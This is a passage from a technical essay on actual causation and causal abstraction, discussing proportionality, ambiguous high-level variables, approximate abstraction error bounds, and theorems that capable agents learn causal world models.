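| Not cyan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet or navy | No | Yes | No |

If C has only single events and their conjunctions, scarlet fails AC2′ because the target would otherwise have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked. Red passes, but so does "not cyan", since Sophie would not have pecked at a cyan target. List and Menzies' test gives the same four verdicts if the closest situations contain only red targets.

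Halpern and Pass use the second set to recover the 2015 definition in the closest-state account. If τ is "scarlet or cyan", a target that was not scarlet would have to be cyan, so scarlet now passes AC2′. They state a theorem that the two definitions then agree. But AC3′, read literally, excludes scarlet, because the weaker event "scarlet or crimson" is now in C and also passes AC2′. They treat AC3′ as immediate in the proof, which is correct for a single variable with two values but not for a color with four. This choice of C also makes "scarlet or navy" a cause, although Sophie never pecks at navy.

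If C contains every statement about the color, AC3′ selects the weakest statements that pass AC2′, which are "not cyan" and "not navy". Red fails AC3′ because it is more specific than either.

We can obtain Yablo's verdict by letting C contain "red" and "not red" as well as the individual shades, and considering only candidate causes from C. Red is then the only cause, whichever alternatives are closest. But this works only because we put the high-level concept "red" into C ourselves, so the verdict cannot show that it was the right concept to use.

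Adding too many disjunctions makes the definition useless. Suppose C contains "the trainer is left-handed or Sophie does not peck", and the trainer is left-handed. If the trainer were not left-handed and the disjunction still held, Sophie would not peck, so the trainer's left-handedness satisfies AC2′. Halpern and Pass warn that any true statement could become a cause in this way.

Halpern and Pass also give an example in which neither treatment of the alternatives is always right. Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because he could have entered the right code. If we consider only the closest alternative, running away is a cause only if he would have entered the right code, for instance because he knew it. They find the closest-alternative approach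 more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but prefer the 2015 verdict for a one-digit code. They are exploring whether to allow only disjunctions of normal alternatives.

AC3′ also favors weaker statements, even when they are not sufficient for the effect. For the pigeon that pecks only at crimson, "red" passes AC2′ because she would not peck at cyan or navy. If "red" is in C, then crimson is not a cause, although it is the only color she pecks at. List and Menzies avoid this with condition (i), which "red" fails.

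Halpern and Pass include such a requirement in their definition of explanation. An explanation must be sufficient for the effect in every state that the person asking considers possible, and no weaker statement may also be sufficient. Suppose this person considers all four colors possible and C contains every statement about the color. Then the explanation of Sophie's peck is that the target was red. "Not cyan" is not sufficient, because the target might have been navy, and "scarlet" fails because "red" is weaker and also sufficient. For the other pigeon, the explanation is that the target was crimson. This definition of explanation therefore gives the proportional answer, even though the accompanying definition of cause does not reliably do so.

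### Objections and replies

Sober and Shapiro (2012), in *Against proportionality*, reject the proportionality requirement both as part of the meaning of causal claims and as a pragmatic rule for making them. Their criticism assumes that causal claims compare the cause with some alternative. In Sophie's case, someone who knows that the target was either scarlet or cyan learns as much from "scarlet" as from "red".

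Critics have also objected that the proportionality requirement would make many ordinary claims false. People say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates' death, but another lethal poison would also have killed him, so a proportional cause would be that he drank something lethal, or even that he did something fatal.

The requirement can also favor artificial disjunctions. Suppose Sophie pecks at red targets and also whenever a bell rings. If the bell had rung and the target had not been red, she would still have pecked. So "the target was red or the bell rang" screens off "the target was red", which then no longer qualifies as a cause. Some defenders respond that the different ways of realizing a cause must resemble one another. That would exclude both this disjunction and "scarlet or navy", but it requires a measure of similarity, as does the closest-alternatives test.

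Woodward points out that most critics attack the idea that a causal claim must be proportional to be true. We can instead treat proportionality as a reason to prefer one true claim to another. "The scarlet color caused the peck" would then be true, as it is under the 2015 definition, but would omit that Sophie also pecks at other shades of red. In the Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Christopher Hitchcock links the topic to Woodward's wider proposal that philosophers should distinguish between kinds of causal relationship, not only between causes and non-causes. Maslen considers whether people's judgments about the pigeon come from naming causes loosely or from the contrast they have in mind. Either would explain the judgments without a proportionality constraint on causation itself.

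A preference for proportionality does not necessarily favor the high-level model. In the Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney compares a two-position switch with a ten-position dial for the same light bulb. Both give complete control over whether the bulb is on, so the dial is as proportional as the switch, even though some of its positions are redundant. Likewise, the variable for the exact color predicts Sophie's pecks as well as "red" does. Kinney adds that the criterion counts against coarse models that lose any information about the effect, and that Woodward says much less about nondeterministic systems.

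Whether proportionality is a condition for truth or only a preference matters for an instruction such as "do not cause a spill". Suppose a robot can open a tank's only inlet valve to any whole percentage, and the tank spills if the valve is more than 50% open. The robot opens it to 70%. The tank would also have spilled at the closest alternatives, 69% and 71%. If the robot's model represents only exact settings, then by List and Menzies' test the 70% setting did not cause the spill. The same holds for every other setting above 50%, so the robot could never violate the instruction. Under the 2015 definition, each of these settings is a cause, because closing the valve would have prevented the spill. List and Menzies' test identifies "more than 50% open" as the cause, but only in a model that can express it.

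## High-level variables that no low-level intervention can set

In a constructive abstraction, we can set any high-level variable by setting the low-level variables in its cell, and all settings of the cell with the same summary have the same effect on the other high-level variables. Many familiar summaries lack one of these properties. Lowering a person's total cholesterol can have different effects depending on how we lower it. Two pixel counts that share some pixels cannot take every combination of values. Changing the mass of a moving object changes both its kinetic and its potential energy. A causal question about such a variable may have no definite answer in the low-level model, or its answer may depend on a state that cannot occur there.

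### Total cholesterol

Suppose a person develops heart disease exactly when LDL minus HDL is at least 100. A patient with an LDL of 160 and an HDL of 40 has a difference of 120, and so has the disease. To test whether the patient's total cholesterol (LDL plus HDL) of 200 caused it, we might lower the total to 150. If the new values are 110 and 40, the difference is 70 and the disease disappears. If they are 130 and 20, the difference is 110 and the disease remains. Lowering the total to 150 is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, meaning its effect depends on which low-level change carries it out.

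How ambiguous it is depends on the new total. HDL cannot be negative, so the difference can never exceed the total.

| New total | The disease remains if HDL is |
|---|---|
| 180 | 40 or less |
| 150 | 25 or less |
| 120 | 10 or less |
| Below 100 | Never |

A total below 100 removes the disease whatever the mixture. The 2015 definition requires only one alternative value that removes the effect, so the total of 200 is a cause if the variable's range includes values below 100. The verdict is ambiguous if the range starts at 120, or if the question is whether a total of 200 rather than 150 caused the disease.

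Raising the total can also remove the disease. If HDL rises from 40 to 70 and LDL stays at 160, the total rises to 230 but the difference falls to 90. Setting LDL to 140 and HDL to 60 removes the disease without changing the total. The causes are clear at the low level. The LDL of 160 and the HDL of 40 are each a cause of the disease, because a lower LDL or a higher HDL would have prevented it.

### Counts that share pixels

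Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. The high-level model's two variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each can range from 0 to 5,000. The two halves share the upper-left quarter, so the counts can differ only because of the upper-right and lower-left quarters. Those have 2,500 pixels each, so the counts never differ by more than 2,500.

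No low-level intervention sets the upper count alone. Fixing that count requires setting every pixel in the upper half, including the upper-left quarter, so the left count can then take only 2,501 of its 5,001 possible values. An intervention on the upper count alone would have to allow all 5,001. Beckers and Halpern give a different argument, that such an intervention would allow impossible pairs of counts, which differ by more than 2,500. Their argument does not cover an upper count of exactly 2,500, but their conclusion holds there too.

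They allow interventions only on both counts together, and they classify the result as a τ-abstraction. However, one of their conditions is that the map τ reaches every high-level state. Their definition of a model gives each variable its own range and counts every combination of values as a state, so the high-level states are all 25,010,001 pairs of values from 0 to 5,000. In 6,252,500 of these, about a quarter, the counts differ by more than 2,500, so no picture produces them. The example therefore fails the condition as stated, though it would meet it if a model could exclude these combinations.

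Because of these impossible states, the high-level model can contain causes that the low-level model lacks. Suppose a warning light is on whenever the two counts differ by at most 3,000, and the picture is completely white. In the high-level model, setting the upper count to 4,000 while the left count stays at 0 turns the light off, so the upper count being 0 is a cause of the light being on. In the low-level model, no set of pixels is a cause, because the light is on for every possible picture.

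A verdict can also carry over when its witness is impossible at the low level. Suppose a buzzer sounds when the upper count is at least 2,000, and the upper and left halves of the picture are all black. In the high-level model, the upper count of 5,000 is a cause of the buzzing. Every witness lowers the upper count below 2,000 while the left count stays at 5,000. No picture has these counts, since a black left half includes 2,500 black pixels in the upper half. But the verdict still has low-level counterparts, because any 3,001 pixels of the upper half are together a cause of the buzzing. Turning them white also lowers the left count, but this doesn't affect the buzzer.

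Choosing different variables avoids the problem. Beckers and Halpern suggest a single count of the black pixels in the two halves taken together. We can keep more detail with three counts, one each for the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left quarters. These quarters do not overlap, so every combination of counts is possible. The warning light then depends on the difference between the upper-right and lower-left counts. That difference never exceeds 2,500, and no count is a cause of the light being on.

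### Changing the mass of a moving object

In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level variables are an object's mass m, velocity v and height h, and the high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Their formula translates setting only the mass into no high-level intervention at all. But if the mass, velocity and height are all 1, doubling the mass doubles the energies from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62. Beckers and Halpern resolve this conflict by allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables, which correspond to setting both energies.

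Under this restriction, the mass has no high-level event of its own. Suppose an object dents a plate if its total energy is at least 100 joules. It has a mass of 4 kg, a velocity of 10 m/s and a height of 5 m, so its kinetic energy is 200 joules and its potential energy is 196.2 joules. Neither energy is a cause of the dent by itself, because the other is enough to dent the plate, but the two are jointly a cause. At the low level, the velocity and the height are jointly a cause. The mass is a cause by itself, because with a mass of 1 kg the energies would be 50 and 49.05 joules, a total of 99.05. The mass therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each energy has a degree of 1/2.

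The two energies can vary separately, unlike the two pixel counts. At a fixed positive mass, changing the velocity changes only the kinetic energy, and changing the height changes only the potential energy. We can therefore carry out any high-level witness at the low level in the same context. An intervention that changes only the mass matches a high-level intervention on both energies.

### The abstract invariance condition

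Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the condition that total cholesterol violates. Let f_C(v, u) be the contents that the equations give to cell C when the other variables have their values in state v and the context is u. Let τ_C be the function that summarizes cell C. The abstract invariance condition requires that, for all low-level states v₁ and v₂ with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), every context u and every cell C,

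τ_C(f_C(v₁, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v₂, u)).

Two low-level states with the same summary must have the same effects on the high-level variables. In Xia and Bareinboim's version of the cholesterol example, HDL and LDL are each either 0 or 1. The probability of disease is 0.9 if only LDL is 1 and 0.1 if only HDL is 1, although total cholesterol is 1 in both cases.

The condition, read literally, also fails for the manager's model of the tank because that model drops the flow through the second pipe. The condition is reasonable if we first remove the dropped variables by substitution. It should also ignore effects within a cell, since setting the whole cell overrides them.

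Other sums carry the same risk. *Neural Causal Abstractions* uses the example of calories, counting 4 for each gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 for each gram of fat. A dish with 90 grams of carbohydrate has as many calories as one with 40 grams of fat, so calories are a safe summary for predicting body mass only if such dishes have the same effect on it. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually assume this condition, although they can rarely check it without knowing the true low-level model. Methods that compress data violate it whenever they discard a detail that matters later.

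Xia and Bareinboim also describe a weaker condition, from work by Chalupka and colleagues, which requires only that low-level values with the same summary give the same probabilities of an outcome. This condition is easier to check, but it is too weak for actual causation because, like an exact transformation, it compares only probabilities.

### Averaging over realizations

Xia and Bareinboim's repair replaces the missing answer with a probability distribution over the low-level settings that realize a high-level value. They illustrate it with two insurance companies. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. The insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but only 0.1 under plan 2.

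| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of company A's customers | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of company B's customers | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Probability of approval | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The high-level model includes only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so giving a customer a cheap plan is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as choosing a cheap plan at random, in the proportions found at the customer's company. At company A, 80% of cheap plans are plan 1, so the probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company B it is 0.26. If 70% of customers are with company A, the overall probability of approval is 0.596.

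In general, if an intervention sets a high-level variable to y, the probability that its cell has contents c is

P(c | the summary of c is y, and the values of the variable's parents),

where the parents are the variables in its equation. The rule is more complicated if the model omits a common cause of two variables. To build the high-level model, Xia and Bareinboim split each low-level variable into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part here is whether the plan is cheap, and the hidden part is which cheap plan it is. The hidden part becomes an external variable that the equation for approval can use. They call the result a projected abstraction. They prove that it gives the same probabilities as the low-level model for every observation, intervention and counterfactual about the high-level variables, provided that we interpret high-level interventions in this way.

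They considered several other interpretations. They thought that always choosing plan 1, or always taking the lowest or highest possible probability, was arbitrary and unlikely to match what people mean. Using the plan that the customer would otherwise have had doesn't help if that plan is expensive. That plan is also usually unobservable after an intervention, and relying on it introduces hidden common causes. Using fixed proportions for all customers would ignore the difference between the companies. They acknowledge that a different choice might suit some purposes better.

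The repair adds causal arrows to the high-level model. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the high-level model, it also affects approval directly, because the company determines which cheap plan a customer is likely to have. Xia and Bareinboim tested whether such an arrow matters on images of handwritten digits. Even digits were mostly blue and odd digits mostly red, blue images were more often light, and a label recorded the color with a 10% error rate. The high-level model recorded only whether an image was light or dark. Under their rule, forcing an image to be light gives a "red" label with probability 0.14 for the digit 0 and 0.74 for the digit 1. A model without an arrow from the digit to the label must give the same probability for both digits, and its error did not shrink with more data. The model with the arrow had an error that shrank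 with more data and was lower than that of a model trained on the full images.

### What an actual-cause verdict becomes

Xia and Bareinboim's theorems cover probabilities, not actual causes, so the following derivation is original. In a context where Y = y and the effect φ both happen, we draw the contents of Y's cell from the distribution for an alternative value y′ and hold the cells of the witness variables W at their actual contents. The probability that Y's being y rather than y′ caused φ is then the probability that the drawn contents remove φ. If the abstract invariance condition holds, all possible contents have the same result, so this probability is 0 or 1.

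Suppose that, among people with the cholesterol patient's diet and a total of 150, 70% have an LDL of 110 and an HDL of 40, and the other 30% have an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 20. Then the verdict that a total of 200 rather than 150 caused the patient's disease has a probability of 0.7. If the proportions were reversed for another diet, the probability would be 0.3 for a patient on that diet with the same LDL and HDL. The verdict therefore depends partly on facts about other people.

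The verdict can be more definite in the low-level model than in the high-level one. Suppose a customer has the expensive plan and an approved claim, and that the insurer would also have approved the claim under plan 1 but not under plan 2. In the low-level model, having plan 3 is a cause of the approval, because the insurer would have refused the claim under plan 2. In the high-level model, the verdict that the expensive plan caused the approval has a probability of 0.2 at company A and 0.8 at company B.

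A positive probability still guarantees a low-level counterpart, by the same downward argument as for a constructive abstraction. The converse fails because a change within the cell may remove the effect without changing the summary. For instance, changing LDL to 140 and HDL to 60 would prevent the patient's disease but leave the total at 200.

The derivation departs from Xia and Bareinboim's rule by holding the cells of W at their actual contents. Suppose a customer of company A has plan 1 and an approved claim. Company B would have sold the customer plan 3, which would also have led to approval, while plan 2 would not. In the low-level model, the choice of company is not a cause of the approval. But under Xia and Bareinboim's rule, a witness can hold the plan at "cheap" and switch the company to B, which gives the customer plan 2 with probability 0.8 and so makes the company a cause with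 that probability. Holding the plan at plan 1 removes this false cause. Xia and Bareinboim's objections to using a customer's own plan concern what we can estimate from data, and they do not apply when we know the context.

The probability should also refer to a stated alternative. Under the 2015 definition, it is enough that some alternative removes the effect, and Xia and Bareinboim draw the contents for different high-level values separately. If there are five other possible totals and each removes the disease with probability 1/2, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. With only one alternative, the probability is 50%. Dividing the scale more finely would make the total seem more like a cause, even if nothing else changed.

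Averaging does not help with the pixel counts or the energies, because projected abstractions require separate cells, and the two counts share 2,500 pixels while the two energies share the mass. No distribution over pictures can represent an upper count of 4,000 with a left count of 0, because no such picture exists. We can merge the two high-level variables into one whose values are the pairs that can occur. The warning light then has no cause among the pixels at either level. For the object that dented the plate, the pair of energies is a cause, and its counterparts include the mass alone and the velocity and height together. However, the merged variable cannot show that one energy was a cause and the other was not.

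## Verdicts under approximate abstraction

The arguments for carrying verdicts between levels apply only when the two models agree exactly on every allowed intervention. In practice, high-level models seldom match low-level ones exactly. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a thin gas closely but not perfectly. An approximate abstraction is a high-level model whose predictions stay within a stated distance of the low-level model's. A small distance does not by itself guarantee that an actual-cause verdict carries over, because the verdict depends on particular interventions in one context, while the distance may be an average over many contexts and interventions.

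### Wind and sea temperature in the Pacific

El Niño is a recurrent warming of the eastern Pacific. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) tested whether it emerges from detailed measurements. They used 13,140 weekly maps of wind along the equator and as many of sea temperature, each a grid of 9 × 55 values. They grouped two wind maps if both gave the same probabilities for the temperature maps, and two temperature maps if they were equally probable given any one wind map. They set the number of groups to four for each kind of map. The table shows how often each temperature group occurred with each wind group.

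| Wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The algorithm had no information about when El Niño had occurred, but one of the groups it found roughly matches El Niño. About 75% of the maps in that group met the usual definition, a temperature at least 0.5°C above normal in a reference region. Chalupka and colleagues point out that probabilities almost never satisfy the grouping conditions exactly, and that any science with coarse variables must presume the conditions hold approximately. They warn against reading the table causally, because the data are observational and sea temperature and wind affect each other.

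Beckers and colleagues simplify this case into their running example. In the low-level model, the wind map and some external factors determine the temperature map. The high-level model has one variable each for the type of wind and the type of sea temperature.

### Distances between models

To compare the two models, we need a metric d, which gives the distance between any two high-level states. For a low-level context u and an allowed intervention i, we use it to measure how far apart the two sides of the abstraction equation are. Beckers and colleagues define the distance between the models as

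min over κ of max over i and u of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(κ(u), ω(i))).

The maximum is the worst disagreement for a given context map κ, and the minimum is the smallest such value over all choices of κ. The high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the distance is at most α, and an exact τ-abstraction if the distance is 0.

If the contexts have probabilities, other distances are available.

| Distance | How it treats contexts | How it treats interventions |
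|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Takes the largest error | Takes the largest error |
| Expected error | Averages the error | Takes the worst low-level intervention |
| Chance of a serious error | Takes the probability that the error is at least β | Takes the worst low-level intervention |
| Expected error with likely interventions | Averages the error | Averages over the low-level ways to carry out each high-level intervention, then takes the worst high-level one |

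The last distance is useful when some realizations of a summary are very unlikely. A room could in principle average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but a heater with a fan will almost never produce that state. The distance weights each realization by its probability, so that state counts for almost nothing.

Beckers and colleagues let the user choose the metric, since a researcher may care about some variables and not others. They allow a variable to have a weight of 0, although a distance that ignores a variable is not strictly a metric. With that weight, a model can have a distance of 0 while being wrong about the variable every time. If the ignored variable is the spill, the distance is useless for deciding what caused the spill.

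The order of summarizing and approximating also matters. If we first summarize exactly and then replace the high-level model by one within α of it, the total error is at most α. If we approximate first, the summary can magnify the error. A low-level model of an election that gets one vote wrong is very close to the truth, but if the result is 50–49, it may give the wrong winner. Beckers and colleagues therefore bound the error in this case by α times the largest factor by which the summary magnifies a difference.

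### What a small distance protects

A worst-case distance between the two models can guarantee that some verdicts carry over. Suppose a tank overflows when its level would exceed 100 cm, and the high-level model predicts this level to within 2 cm in every context and under every allowed intervention. It predicts 110 cm with both valves open and 95 cm with valve 1 closed. The true levels are then 108 to 112 cm and 93 to 97 cm, so valve 1 being open is a cause of the overflow in the detailed model too. If the high-level model had predicted 99 cm with valve 1 closed, the true level could be above or below 100 cm, and the verdict would be uncertain.

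A small expected error gives no such protection. Suppose an operator fills a tank every morning by opening valve 2. On one morning in 1,000, dirt clogs that valve's pipe, so she opens valve 1 as well. In the high-level model, the tank fills whenever at least one valve is open. The model is wrong only if valve 1 is closed, valve 2 is open and the pipe is clogged. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the expected error is 0.001 even for the worst intervention.

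On a morning when both valves were open, valve 1 was the cause of the tank filling and valve 2 contributed nothing, because the second pipe was clogged. The high-level model treats each valve as part of a cause, so it is wrong about valve 2 on every morning when both valves are open. The worst-case distance is 1, which reveals the problem, but it would also be 1 if the model failed only in a context that never mattered.

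Even without such a coincidence, a small error in the probabilities can make a larger share of verdicts wrong when the effect is rare. Suppose the El Niño table gave the true effects of changing the wind, and wind and sea temperature had no common causes. A westerly wind would then be a cause of every El Niño, because none occurs with any other wind. If the true probability with each of the other winds were 0.02 instead of 0, the table would hardly change. But the contexts in which a westerly wind leads to El Niño have a total probability of 0.25, and up to 0.02/0.25 = 8% of them would produce one whatever the wind, so the verdict that the westerly wind was a cause would be wrong there.

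Beckers and colleagues prove that if the abstraction map is constructive, we can always change the low-level equations so that the high-level model becomes an exact abstraction. The verdicts then carry over to the changed model, not to the original one. In their construction, setting a dropped variable affects nothing else. If we applied this construction to the software's model of the tank, stopping the flow through the second pipe would no longer prevent any spill, and valve 2 would become part of a cause.

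### How errors add up across witnesses

The following calculation is original. Suppose a high-level model has a candidate cause, an effect and ten other variables, all binary. To test whether the candidate is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition, we change it while holding some subset of the ten others at their actual values, and check whether the effect still occurs. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets requires one such check. Suppose the model gives the wrong result for each check in a fraction ε of contexts. By the union bound, which adds up these error rates, the fraction of contexts with at least one wrong result is at most 1,024ε.

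| Error rate per query | Union bound for 1,024 queries | Probability of a wrong answer if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.24 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.024 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.102 | 9.7% |
| 0.00001 | 0.010 | 1.0% |

The bound on the risk of a wrong verdict is 1,024 times ε, the error rate per query. An error rate of 0.001 therefore gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing, while 0.00001 limits the risk to about 1%. The true risk depends on how the errors cluster. If the model answers all 1,024 queries wrongly in the same few contexts, the risk is only ε.

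Not every wrong answer changes the verdict. If the candidate is not a cause, no query removes the effect, so a wrong answer to any of the 1,024 queries creates a false witness and the model calls the candidate a cause. If the candidate is a cause, the model needs only one genuine witness, and it misses any given witness with probability at most ε. With independent errors at a rate of 0.001, the model would call a non-cause a cause 64% of the time but miss a true cause at most 0.1% of the time. Someone who can run the detailed model can check a claimed witness with a single run, but needs all 1,024 runs to confirm that there is no witness.

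Checking whether an event is part of a cause can require many more queries. Each of the eleven variables other than the effect can be changed, held at its actual value or left free. At least one must change, which gives 3¹¹ − 2¹¹ = 175,099 queries. Even at an error rate of 0.00001, the union bound is 1.75.

These figures assume that ε is the error rate for the witness queries themselves, which an average over other interventions doesn't give. The distances that Beckers and colleagues define do cover interventions on several variables at once, because some models differ only when we set more than one. An older measure they discuss can miss such differences, because it counts only the pairs of variables for which setting one has a different effect on the other in the two models. The calculation also doesn't cover witnesses that hold dropped variables fixed.

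### Testing the measures on simulated systems

A measured error that stands in for a guarantee should at least separate good high-level models from bad ones. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. The systems include a gas of interacting particles, a predator-prey population, a transistor circuit, the 6502 processor and a small neural network compiled from a known program. For each system, they also built faulty versions, for example with a wrong equation or added noise.

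Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, is an average over random tests. In its top-down version, each test has four steps:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Choose a random setting of the corresponding cells that summarizes to those values.
3. Run both models, and summarize the low-level result.
4. Record the difference between the two outcomes.

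Some tests also disturb the dropped variables at random, which should not change the outcome if the high-level model correctly omits them. Méloux and colleagues average the errors instead of taking the worst one because an average is easier to estimate from samples.

All scores were scaled to between 0 and 1, and the target was for valid models to score at most 0.10 and faulty ones at least 0.15. Measures based on interventions came closest to this target. Measures that compare only outputs, or the information that the models contain, often failed.

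They then built six subtle faults. In one, a hidden backup path affects the outcome only when two dropped variables differ, which happens only if someone disturbs them. Only the versions of the causal abstraction error that disturb dropped variables detected all six faults. The other versions missed the backup path and a hidden resource that affects the number of prey. Interchange-intervention accuracy, a common test for neural networks, detected only two faults.

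For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a fault nearly every time. But detection here means that 100 scores for a valid model differ significantly from 100 scores for a faulty one. Someone with a single model of unknown quality has no valid version to compare it with.

Rare faults also take more tests to find. Méloux and colleagues studied a neural network that ranks the numbers in a sequence. A wrong description of this network fails only if the first number is the smallest, which happens in one out of ℓ sequences of length ℓ. They calculated that detecting the fault 95% of the time would take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their measurements followed this trend closely. They conclude that if a description fails on a fraction p of inputs, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/p.

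Error rates as low as those above are hard to detect by testing. When the failure rate p is small, it takes about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is 3,000 tests for a rate of 0.001 and 300,000 for 0.00001. Thirty tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Random testing is also unlikely to reach a particular witness. In the model with twelve binary variables, consider a witness that changes the candidate and holds five others fixed. If a test can set any number of variables, the probability that it sets exactly these six to exactly these values is

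1/12 × 1/924 × 1/64 = 1/709,632,

where 924 is the number of ways to choose six variables out of twelve. An error confined to this query would barely affect the average, but it could reverse the verdict.

The gas example shows that a good score holds only for the conditions tested. At a density of 0.05, in the simulation's units, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023 when predicting pressure from volume and temperature, well below the limit of 0.10. Above a density of 0.45, its error was close to 1. If we ask whether the gas's large volume was a cause of its low pressure, the witness might involve compressing the gas tenfold, to a density of 0.5, where the law fails. The scores also depend on which quantities we set. The van der Waals equation, a refinement of the ideal gas law, had a smaller error when predicting pressure (0.014), but a larger one when predicting volume from pressure and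 temperature (0.052, against 0.040).

None of the tests concerned actual causes. Méloux and colleagues leave to future work comparisons that match individual random contexts across the two levels. For the gas, which has a random simulator, they compare only distributions, which do not determine verdicts in single contexts.

Disturbing the dropped variables comes closest to testing what changes verdicts in the tank example. If we set both valves at random and replace the flow through the second pipe with a random value, the manager's model mispredicts the spill whenever valve 1 is closed and the flow doesn't match valve 2, which happens a quarter of the time. But a high error rate would not prove that any verdict is wrong. In the bottle example, dropping only the variable for Suzy's hit leaves the verdicts unchanged, although disturbing that variable can change whether the bottle shatters.

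This step rarely had any effect in the benchmark. Méloux and colleagues exempt variables they declare internal, such as the wires between a circuit's inputs and outputs. They report that only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and a gene network, had any other dropped variables, though their description of the logic circuit implies that it had none. The flow through the second pipe lies between the valves and the spill, so a modeler could exempt it in the same way. The manager's model would then have an error of exactly 0, even though its verdict on valve 2 differs.

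## Finding human concepts in an agent's world model

So far, we have compared only models whose variables somebody had listed. The engineers who wrote the tank's control software can point to the variable for the flow through the second pipe. A trained neural network comes with no such list. Before we can ask whether a verdict carries over to the network's model of the plant, we need reason to think that the network has a causal model, and then a way to find the manager's concepts in it.

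### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it makes good decisions however its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph of variables with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the outcome. The environment changes through local interventions, which alter one variable without regard to the others, such as by fixing its value or swapping yes and no, and through random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has happened.

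The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot decides whether to put a bucket under a tank. Its loss is 1 if it uses the bucket, 4 if there is a spill without the bucket, and 0 otherwise. We want to find the probability p of a spill when somebody opens the valve. We tell the robot that somebody has opened the valve and that, with probability 1 − q, somebody has also prevented any spill. Without the bucket, the expected loss is 4pq, so an optimal robot switches to the bucket when q rises above 1/(4p). If it switches at q = 1/3, then p is 3/4. Suppose a similar test with the valve closed gives a spill probability of 0. Since the two probabilities differ, the valve affects the spill.

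Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems, an optimal agent's decisions under all such changes determine the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions require a precise coincidence, such as a variable that changes only the spread of another variable's values and never the expected utility. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the optimum by up to δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may omit the weakest causal links.

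The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision does not influence the variables that utility depends on. A robot with a bucket meets the second condition, but one that opens valves does not. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to agents like the valve-opening robot. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses that case.

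Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

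The method offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, we could ask a robot to turn a valve 100 times and let it aim either for the valve to stick at most 30 times or for it to stick more than 30 times. A competent robot pursues the more probable outcome, which shows whether the valve's chance of sticking is above or below roughly 0.3. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the estimate is at most

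√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this bound for a failure rate of 0.1.

| True probability of the transition | Goals of up to 51 steps | Up to 201 steps | Up to 5,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |

For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound in the first column is almost seven times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and know very little about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action may not have learned any of the probabilities.

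The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and requires agents to be competent only at goals that combine two different sub-goals.

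These theorems do not identify the agent's own variables. Richens and Everitt start from a given set of variables, and Richens and colleagues from a given set of states. The theorems recover a description of the environment in those terms, but the agent may use different ones to compute its decisions. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's beliefs instead of the true probabilities by assuming that it acts almost optimally according to those beliefs, but the researchers still choose the states.

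The 2025 theorem also does not determine the direction of causation between variables that change in the same time step. If each state consists of values of X and Y, almost any transition probabilities are compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X, so an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is right.

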